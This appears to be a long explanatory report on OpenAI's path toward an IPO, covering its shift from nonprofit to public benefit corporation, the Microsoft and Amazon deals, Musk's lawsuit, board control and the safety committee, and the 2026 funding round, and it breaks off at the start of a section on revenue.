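The public learned very little from the submission. SiliconANGLE pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many shares OpenAI planned to sell. Outsiders also couldn't see its audited losses, the terms of its computing contracts, how much of the company each large shareholder owned, or whether some shares would carry extra votes. Investors had only the numbers OpenAI chose to announce and those that leaked.

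They could not follow the review either, so they could not tell how close OpenAI was to listing. A company does not have to disclose how many drafts it has submitted, whether SEC staff have raised a serious accounting problem, or whether it has stopped work altogether.

Submitting a draft does not commit a company to an IPO. The company can stop at any point before the sale. If it stops before filing publicly, it may never have to publish the documents, which Cooley describes as one of the purposes of the process. OpenAI and Anthropic both said their drafts gave them an "option" to go public. The main burdens are legal and audit fees and senior staff's time. When Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, the company had no public S-1 to withdraw.

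A draft does go out of date, though. According to Davis Polk, the current rules require a company whose financial year ends in December to provide audited accounts for that year if it files after 14 February. The May proposals would move that date to about the end of March for newly listing companies. If OpenAI files its S-1 in the spring of 2027 or later, it will have to add audited accounts for 2026, and SEC staff will probably have new questions about them.

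## How a nonprofit laboratory became a company that can list

If OpenAI publishes an S-1, it will have to explain what kind of company it is and who controls it. In 2015 OpenAI had no shares, and from 2019 it had investors whose contracts limited their profits. It moved everyone to ordinary stock in October 2025, seven months before newspapers reported that it was preparing an IPO.

### A nonprofit with nothing to sell

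A nonprofit corporation can accept donations, but it has no owners and cannot distribute profits, so an investor has nothing to buy. OpenAI's founders chose this form and incorporated in Delaware, with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and for OpenAI those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general therefore had a say when OpenAI later wanted to change its structure.

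Donations did not provide enough money. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By early 2026, OpenAI was taking in that much revenue about every 14 hours. In August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, spent six weeks discussing a new structure but could not agree on one, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. Altman and Brockman later testified that Musk had demanded control, while Musk testified that the others would not give him a fair share of the equity. Musk left OpenAI in 2018.

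### The capped-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by its nonprofit. Investors could share the subsidiary's profits up to a cap, which OpenAI set at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

A hypothetical fund, Alder, that invested $10 million on those terms could receive at most $1 billion. If its share of the profits came to $400 million, it would keep everything. If its share came to $3 billion, it would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Suppose a second fund, Birch, joined later, bought an equal share of the profits and accepted a cap of $200 million. If each fund's share came to $400 million, Alder would keep all of its share and Birch would keep half of its own.

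This structure let OpenAI raise billions of dollars, much of it from Microsoft, but it was poorly suited to a stock exchange listing. Shares of the same class have to be interchangeable, but Alder's stake was worth more than Birch's even though both funds had bought the same percentage of the profits. A buyer would have had to read each seller's contract before offering a price. The caps also removed the small chance of an enormous return, which is much of what attracts people to AI shares.

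### The board crisis of November 2023

The nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. But most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he got his job back within days. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, then lost their seats.

Investors could see from Altman's firing that a board they had not elected might remove the chief executive overnight, which would be hard to explain to buyers of a new stock. Anyone counting on the nonprofit to restrain the business also had reason to worry, because the directors had used their legal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out.

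### The recapitalization of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise her on the finances. She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in May 2025 the company dropped that part of the plan.

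The revised plan still gave investors ordinary shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the nonprofit would keep control and own a stake worth more than $100 billion, and the change would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed (Taylor, in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old claims on the company for new ones. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

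Everyone who owns part of OpenAI Group now holds the same type of stock, which rises and falls in value with the company, without a cap, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. Being a public benefit corporation doesn't prevent a company from listing either. Anthropic has the same form, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted at the time, and it listed in November 2026.

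| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Approximate value then | Estimated stake after the spring 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | 22% |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion | 23% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | 55% |

The last column is an estimate. The investors who committed $122 billion in the spring were buying about 14% of the company, which reduces every earlier holder's percentage by about a seventh. The estimate assumes that the Foundation and Microsoft bought none of the new shares and that OpenAI issued no others. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI* reports that Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gave the October figures of 27% and $135 billion, which Microsoft had probably repeated without an update. OpenAI's earlier funding rounds had already reduced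 Microsoft's stake, which would otherwise have been 32.5% in October.

The Foundation also holds a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets. The October stakes imply a company worth about $500 billion, so the Foundation would start to receive shares at a valuation of around $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime. If the Foundation received shares under the warrant, people who bought in an IPO would own a slightly smaller part of the company.

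It is harder to judge whether the nonprofit got a fair price. It gave up its right to everything above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for about a quarter of the company and the warrant. The exchange probably favors the Foundation if OpenAI is worth a trillion dollars in the long run, because many investors would never have reached their caps. But if AI becomes as valuable as OpenAI's founders expected, the nonprofit gave up a great deal, and the warrant returns only some of it. Fair financial treatment of the nonprofit was one of the three aims of Delaware's review, and Bonta's decision not to object also rested on the terms being fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

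### The agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI also needed new terms with Microsoft, its largest outside shareholder and main supplier of computing power. Under the October 2025 agreement (Microsoft, 2025), Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft kept part of its cloud exclusivity until the following spring, although Fortune reported that the October deal had ended it.

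Several of these terms depended on AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had built it. OpenAI would have had to tell investors in a prospectus that nobody could predict when one of its largest expenses would end, because the date depended on the panel's decision and researchers define AGI in different ways.

The companies removed most of this uncertainty on 27 April 2026, less than a month before the IPO reports. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026)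 took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, although two months earlier the companies had said that their definition of AGI had not changed.

The percentage is 20, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and neither company has disclosed the cap. Investors can plan for a payment that ends in 2030 much more easily than for one that ends with AGI. But they will need to know the cap, which would probably first appear in an S-1.

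### What Musk alleged and what he wanted

The other threat to a listing was Musk's lawsuit. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and moved to federal court that August. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the charitable purpose he gave it for. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken that trust and enriched themselves by building a huge business on it. Steven Molo, his lead lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping the two men.

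Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). The remedies he still sought would have been enough to stop an IPO. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, to end OpenAI's for-profit status.

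Musk also wanted the defendants to pay up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had traced that much of the company's value to Musk's donations. The sum is about 3,500 times what Musk gave and larger than the whole spring fundraising. Since the nonprofit would have received the money, OpenAI as a whole might not have become poorer, but the for-profit company's other shareholders could have borne much of the cost.

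OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this. Its lawyers said he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks and had more than 20 witnesses. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and they did not get past that first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

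Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so the question was whether that period had begun before or after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and, by his account, OpenAI removed the profit caps. His date for the caps is doubtful, because investors' returns became unlimited only with the 2025 recapitalization. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to decide the timing herself, leaving it to the jury as a question of fact.

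The jury was only advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its verdict, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed too. The Daily Journal reported that it was also filed too late, while Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* said the jury did not need to consider it once the main claim had failed.

Nobody decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Molo said the evidence on that point was "quite strong in our favor". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Savitt overstated the verdict, because the jurors rejected Musk's account of when he knew about the alleged breach but did not decide whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

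OpenAI won, but the trial also did some damage to its reputation. Molo questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out "morally bankrupt". Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that damaging documents about OpenAI's governance were now permanently public. Lawyers for future shareholders and the SEC staff who review the S-1 can read them.

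### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He had not yet done so in the days after the verdict. The trial covered only three of his dozens of claims, which the judge had split off to hear early. A losing party normally can't appeal until the whole case is over, so Molo, Musk's lawyer, said he would ask the judge for permission to appeal sooner.

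The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because timing is a question of fact, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts can correct legal errors, but they rarely overturn factual findings supported by evidence. Even if Musk won on appeal, the most likely result would be another trial, not an order to break up OpenAI. OpenAI would still have to describe the case in its S-1.

OpenAI has its own claims against Musk. In February 2025 he and a group of investors offered $97.3 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI called this a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising, and in August 2025 the judge let it pursue that claim, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation's stake was worth about a third more than the offer, and the Foundation kept control of the company.

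### Where the short histories went wrong

Most newspaper reports about the IPO gave this history only a sentence or two. Isaac and Metz wrote that Musk's suit aimed to unravel a for-profit company that OpenAI "created last year". The public benefit corporation dates from 2025, but OpenAI had operated a for-profit business since 2019, and the jury's decision depended on those earlier years. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s IPO Filing Might Be Just Days Away* reported that a court had rejected the claim of an illegal conversion but did not mention that Musk had sued too late, so a reader could easily conclude that the court had found the conversion legal.

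Durán wrote that the verdict had "eliminated a key overhang", which is too strong given the promised appeal and the claims still pending. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that the jury had rejected every claim in the suit, but the jury had considered only three. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) described the $38 million as one donation at the 2015 launch, though Musk gave it over several years. Local News Matters covered the trial in far more detail but wrongly dated Altman's firing to 2024 and called him chair of the board, which is Taylor's position.

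The errors about the verdict matter most to an investor. OpenAI can tell shareholders that the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not object to its structure and that Musk's main challenge came too late, but it can't say the verdict found the structure lawful, because it did not win on the merits.

### Who would control a listed OpenAI

The Foundation would keep control even though, by the estimate above, it owns less than a quarter of the company. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and also lets it remove them. These rights appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025. Microsoft and anyone who bought ordinary shares in an IPO would have a claim on the profits but no say in choosing the board.

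The wording may leave ordinary shareholders some power to remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement. In both the California memorandum and Delaware's list of conditions, the word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them. California's terms also restrict new shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares. The S-1 would have to state exactly what each class of share can do.

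OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its main assets, or weaken the Class N shares. A rival could not take over OpenAI against the Foundation's wishes, however many shares it bought on the exchange. The Foundation could give up its Class N shares, but it would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The same notice applies to a change of mission or a move of headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the attorney general time to object and go to court, but not an automatic veto. An ordinary IPO is not one of these changes, so OpenAI could probably list without giving notice as long as it left the Foundation's rights unchanged.

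### The directors' duties and the safety committee

On most business decisions, the directors of OpenAI Group must weigh the mission, the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. Both states insisted on this, and OpenAI agreed to put it in the company's certificate of incorporation.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model ready in March, and its safety staff want two more months of tests. A delay would push sales into the next quarter and might lower the share price. The directors could consider such a loss when setting a subscription price, but they have to ignore it when deciding whether the model is safe to release. Other cases are harder to classify. If the directors cut safety researchers' computing power to serve more customers, they might call it a budget decision, and a critic would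 call it a safety decision. Neither state's conditions include a test for distinguishing the two.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest specific power. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. He can attend all OpenAI Group board meetings but cannot vote.

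The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group overlap almost completely. The Foundation had eight directors in mid-2026, including Altman, and everyone except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Delaware required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. That would still leave six people on both. As Foundation directors, they would appoint themselves to run the company and then supervise their own work. California requires annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy.

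California also required OpenAI Group to have a majority of independent directors, and audit, pay and nominating committees made up only of independent directors. US stock exchanges require much the same of most listed companies, so OpenAI did some of its preparation for an IPO by meeting the state's requirements.

### Would public shareholders weaken the mission?

The worry about an IPO is that shareholders would push OpenAI to put profit first. They could do this through the share price, even though they could not elect new directors. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so a falling price would make it harder to keep them. It may also need to sell more shares to pay for computing power, and it would get less for them after a bad quarter. In 2023 employees and investors overturned a board decision without having a vote, and after an IPO many more people would have money at stake. Altman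 later gave safety as a reason to wait before listing, which suggests he also saw some tension between the two.

The Foundation would also have a financial reason to protect the share price, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI stock. At the spring valuation, its stake was worth about $190 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost it about $19 billion, equal to about three-quarters of the $25 billion it has promised for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. The directors who can stop a release could reduce their charity's wealth by doing so.

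OpenAI's leaders see the same link as a strength. Taylor (2025) argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more money the Foundation will have for its mission. Jennings said the conditions would give safety priority throughout OpenAI. The duty to consider only the mission also gives directors a legal defense. If shareholders sued them for delaying a profitable model, the directors could answer that they were forbidden to consider the lost profit.

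Public disclosure would help in a similar way. OpenAI already has to publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission. Once listed, it would also have to describe the safety committee's powers to investors, and shareholders could sue if the description was misleading. Even investors who care only about money would then have a reason to check that the committee works. But they would learn about most problems only after they happened, and securities law would not require OpenAI to publish every warning the committee gave.

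Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman is a counterexample, though its quick reversal supports Weissman's broader point. Since then the attorneys general have written the nonprofit's powers into binding agreements, which makes them harder to remove. These agreements protect OpenAI well against a takeover by an outsider, but much less well against directors who gradually come to care more about the share price, because the same few people hold most of the seats on both boards.

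## How the $122 billion private round was put together

The October 2025 recapitalization let OpenAI sell stock with no cap on investors' profits, and within four months investors had agreed to buy $110 billion of it. On 27 February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Others joined in March, and OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion on 31 March.

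### Who promised the money

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank accounted for 90% of the total. The other $12 billion came from Microsoft, 24 more institutions that OpenAI named, and individuals. SoftBank led the round with five of those institutions, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price. OpenAI did not say how much Microsoft or any of the others put in.

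Individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks, the first time OpenAI had raised money this way. That leaves less than $9 billion for Microsoft and the 24 others, or under $360 million each on average. OpenAI also announced that ARK Invest would include it in several exchange-traded funds, so people with an ordinary brokerage account could indirectly own a small stake in it.

Separately, OpenAI enlarged its revolving credit facility to about $4.7 billion. Such a facility lets a company borrow from banks, repay the money and borrow again. OpenAI had borrowed nothing under it when the round closed. The lenders included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and JPMorgan, the four banks that newspapers linked to the IPO in May. Banks often lend to a company partly because they hope to earn fees from it later.

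### One share price, three valuations

*OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) put the company's post-money valuation at $840 billion in February. By the end of March it had risen to $852 billion because investors had committed another $12 billion at the same price per share.

Amazon agreed to buy 50,895,254 shares for $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 each, under its *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for the larger part of its investment. Dividing the valuations by that price per share gives a rough count of OpenAI's shares.

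| | Estimated shares | Value at $687.69 each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 1,062 million | $730 billion |
| Sold in the round | 177 million | $122 billion |
| After the round | 1,239 million | $852 billion |

An IPO valuation of $1 trillion would be 37% more than $730 billion but only 17% more than $852 billion. The second comparison is fairer, because public investors would be buying a company that already had the new money, or at least a right to it.

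### How much had arrived

OpenAI described the $122 billion as "committed capital", and much of it had not yet reached the company when the round closed. Amazon had paid $15 billion by the end of March, according to the quarterly report quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). SoftBank had agreed to pay $10 billion on each of 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It made the first payment on time with borrowed money, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Advisor Perspectives had written in February that SoftBank and Nvidia "each invested $30 billion", which was premature for SoftBank and probably for Nvidia.

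Nvidia's payment dates are less clear. Before the announcement, The Information reported that Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay in three installments, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Reuters could not verify the report, but SoftBank's schedule later matched it. In its accounts for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia (2026) reported $43.4 billion of shares and other securities that do not trade on a market, up from $22.3 billion three months earlier. That rise of $21.1 billion covers all of Nvidia's private investments and is well short of the $30 billion it committed to OpenAI. Nvidia had therefore probably not yet paid in full, although the rise would understate its new investments if one of its holdings went public during the quarter and dropped out of the total.

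| Investor | Promised | Paid by 1 April 2026 | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion | $13.7 billion in April–June, $21.3 billion in July |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Not disclosed | Reportedly in installments |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion on 1 July, $10 billion planned for 1 October |
| Everyone else | $12 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

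If the smaller investors had paid in full by 1 April and Nvidia had paid one $10 billion installment, OpenAI had received about $47 billion, or 39% of the $122 billion. If Nvidia had also paid in full, OpenAI had received about $67 billion. By the end of July, Amazon and SoftBank alone had paid $70 billion. SoftBank confirmed its July payment in *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

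OpenAI had accepted staged payments in its previous round, when SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April 2025 and another $22.5 billion that December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Staging suits both sides to some extent, since OpenAI pays for computing over several years and investors can keep their money, or take time to borrow it, until each payment is due. But OpenAI carries the risk that an investor will be unable to pay on time.

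### The $35 billion that an IPO would have released

SoftBank's later payments were mainly tied to set dates, while most of Amazon's money came with conditions. Two days before the February announcement, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the investment might depend on OpenAI going public or building artificial general intelligence.

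Amazon confirmed the IPO condition in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It had to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could choose to buy the shares earlier. If it had not bought them by 31 December 2028, the commitment would normally end.

Amazon blacked out the definition of the milestone. AGI is the most likely candidate, though neither company has confirmed this. The Financial Times identified the milestone as AGI, according to Calcbench, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described it as technological. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* disagreed, citing Altman's remark in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026) that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that stop when AGI arrives.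 GeekWire's reading is doubtful because Altman was talking about agreements that end at AGI, as Microsoft's then did, whereas meeting Amazon's condition would make a payment due.

The IPO clause required OpenAI to notify Amazon after submitting a confidential S-1 and at least six weeks before the expected listing. Amazon had to pay four weeks after the notice or five business days after the public S-1, whichever was later. For a listing on 18 September with a public S-1 on 21 August, OpenAI would have had to send the notice by 7 August, and Amazon would have paid by 4 September, two weeks before trading began. The companies signed the contract in February, almost three months before newspapers reported that OpenAI was preparing a confidential filing, so OpenAI was already treating an IPO as a practical possibility by then.

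An IPO would not have made the payment certain. Amazon could refuse if OpenAI was bankrupt or had agreed to sell itself, and at least one other condition is blacked out. The commitment would also end if the two companies ended their collaboration agreement, which covers the sale of OpenAI's technology through Amazon's cloud.

When the IPO reports appeared on 20 May, Amazon still had $21.3 billion to $35 billion left to pay. OpenAI had earlier considered raising $60 billion from the public. On those figures, a listing would have brought in $81 billion to $95 billion, and the price of Amazon's part would not have depended on what the public would accept. This was a good financial reason to list, but it does not explain the hurry, because an IPO at almost any time before the end of 2028 would have had the same effect.

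Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI without waiting for an IPO. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cited Amazon's 31 July filing. Calcbench had written in May that Amazon would pay the full amount only after an IPO or AGI, but it overlooked Amazon's right to buy early.

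Amazon did not say why it paid. The IPO clause cannot have required it to, because no payment was due under that clause until OpenAI had published an S-1. The milestone may have triggered the payment, but it would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, and Amazon bought them in two parts. A voluntary purchase seems more likely, at least for the $13.7 billion. Amazon could have waited and paid the same price later, so it may have wanted to help a large customer, or to own the shares before anything could end the agreement. By August, OpenAI no longer needed an IPO to collect this money. Six weeks later, Altman ruled out listing in 2026.

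### Following a dollar from Amazon and Nvidia

Amazon is one of OpenAI's suppliers as well as a shareholder. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing over seven years from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*. On the day Amazon announced its investment, the companies added $100 billion over eight years to that agreement. OpenAI promised to use enough of Amazon's own Trainium chips to draw two gigawatts of power, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. It will begin increasing its use of the chips in 2027, according to Amazon's first-quarter results.

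Suppose Amazon pays OpenAI one dollar for shares. Amazon has a dollar less in cash and a dollar more in investments, so it records no expense. OpenAI then pays the dollar to AWS for computing, and Amazon records a dollar of revenue. If AWS spends 65 cents on electricity, chips and staff to provide the service, Amazon reports a profit of 35 cents. Overall, it has spent only 65 cents and still owns the shares. OpenAI has in effect paid for the computing with stock, so it has no less cash than before, but its other shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the company.

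A dollar that Nvidia invests in OpenAI returns to it indirectly, because OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's chips in data centers that other companies run, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If OpenAI pays the dollar to CoreWeave as rent, CoreWeave might spend 60 cents of it on Nvidia chips, which Nvidia receives as revenue, and the rest on buildings, power and interest. But CoreWeave usually buys the chips first and recovers the cost from the rent, so Nvidia may record the sale before OpenAI has paid anything. Some of Amazon's money can also reach Nvidia, since the November contract gave OpenAI access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia processors at AWS.

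Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI promised to spend $138 billion with AWS. Amazon's investment could cover 36% of that commitment, and OpenAI has to find the rest from customers, lenders or other investors. The percentage only compares totals, because nobody can trace individual dollars once they are in OpenAI's bank account.

### The objection that the deals are circular

Critics say such deals make demand look stronger than it is. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money with the supplier, and the supplier's sales rise although no one else has bought anything. Other investors may take those sales as evidence of demand for AI and pay more for both companies' shares. If the customer runs into trouble, the supplier loses sales and its investment at the same time.

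When the CNBC presenter Andrew Ross Sorkin raised this, Altman agreed that the arrangement would be circular if people were unwilling to pay for AI services. But he said that revenue was growing extremely quickly, and that companies were investing in one another only because they had to build data centers before the revenue arrived. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the investment and the cloud contract were separate. He argued that OpenAI would not use Trainium chips if they weren't "compelling", and said they offered 30% to 40% better performance for the price.

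Altman's answer is right in principle. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month came from subscribers, advertisers and businesses, and hardly any of them were its investors. But its spending commitments are large relative to that revenue. The two AWS contracts average about $18 billion a year, three-quarters of OpenAI's annualized March revenue, and AWS is only one of its suppliers. How sensible or circular the deals look will depend on whether OpenAI keeps growing fast.

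Jassy's answer is weaker. A good price explains why OpenAI would choose Trainium over another chip, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have afforded so much computing without Amazon's money. The investment and the commercial relationship also weren't really separate. The $35 billion commitment would end with the collaboration agreement, and the Amazon contract has a blacked-out list of conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements".

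Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, justified his company's investment mainly by the quality of OpenAI's work. "I believe in OpenAI," he told reporters in Taipei, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026). In August, Nvidia went further and disclosed credit support of up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. That is 3.5 times Nvidia's investment in the round, but credit support generally means promising to cover payments that someone else fails to make, so Nvidia may never have to spend the money. The promise also helps build a data center that will probably need a great many AI chips.

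The objection also applies to the valuation. A supplier can afford to pay more for shares if it expects to earn some of the money back through sales, so $730 billion may be more than a purely financial investor would have offered. SoftBank also has business ties to OpenAI, as one of its data center partners. It is some reassurance that investors with nothing obvious to sell to OpenAI, such as T. Rowe Price and the University of California's investment office, joined at the same valuation. But companies that do business with OpenAI supplied at least 90% of the money. An IPO would test the price better, because most of the buyers would have no other reason to want OpenAI to succeed.

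### Why the round led towards an IPO

OpenAI was preparing to list just after raising more money privately than any company had raised in an IPO. Friar told Bloomberg that the round "blows out of the water even the largest IPO", according to Claw Times. Altman said in February that the money would last a long time. He expected OpenAI to need more eventually but did not know what form that funding would take.

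Few investors in the private market could write such large checks. To repeat the round without its three biggest backers, OpenAI would have needed about 340 institutions investing $360 million each. Many of the obvious candidates were also backing its main rival, Anthropic. Advisor Perspectives noted that OpenAI and Anthropic drew on an overlapping group of venture funds and technology companies, and Amazon and Nvidia had both invested in Anthropic.

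OpenAI could not count on its biggest backers to invest as much again. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a $100 billion deal, which Nvidia replaced with the $30 billion investment, according to CTV News' *Nvidia CEO hints at end of investments in OpenAI, Anthropic*. Huang said on 4 March that investing the full $100 billion was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). SoftBank was borrowing to make its payments. Later reports of a private round at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion suggest that private investors had more money left than Huang's remark implied, but OpenAI could hardly plan on that in the spring.

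The public markets are much bigger, as Friar pointed out in April, and a listed company can go back to them after its IPO. OpenAI's first public sale would probably have raised less than the private round, about $60 billion compared with $122 billion. The larger benefit would have come from later share sales, which do not require months of negotiation with a handful of companies.

Altman told CNBC there was "definitely some excitement" among existing investors about going public. The shares in this round were preferred stock, which usually entitles its owners to be repaid before common shareholders if the company is sold or fails. SoftBank's shares convert automatically to common stock in an IPO, so it would lose that protection but could eventually sell its shares on an exchange.

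Being able to sell matters a good deal to SoftBank. It expected to have put $64.6 billion into OpenAI by October and to own about 13% of the company, a stake worth roughly $111 billion at the spring valuation. Very few private buyers could buy even a tenth of that. The people who invested through their banks have far smaller stakes but face a similar difficulty in selling them.

Investors in the round also need later buyers to pay more than $687.69 a share to make a profit. If OpenAI were valued at $1 trillion before selling any more shares, the price would be about $807, a gain of 17%. An IPO valuation below $852 billion would leave these investors with a paper loss, including some that OpenAI depends on for chips and data centers.

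## OpenAI's revenue, losses and computing bills

OpenAI needed the $122 billion because it spends far more than it earns. In 2025 it spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Revenue has grown quickly since then, but OpenAI lost more on its operations in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

OpenAI announces revenue and user numbers when it chooses to, and most of what outsiders know about its losses comes from leaks. The best leak is a set of audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. For 2026, newspapers have relied on figures that OpenAI gave its investors, which auditors may not have checked.

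### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

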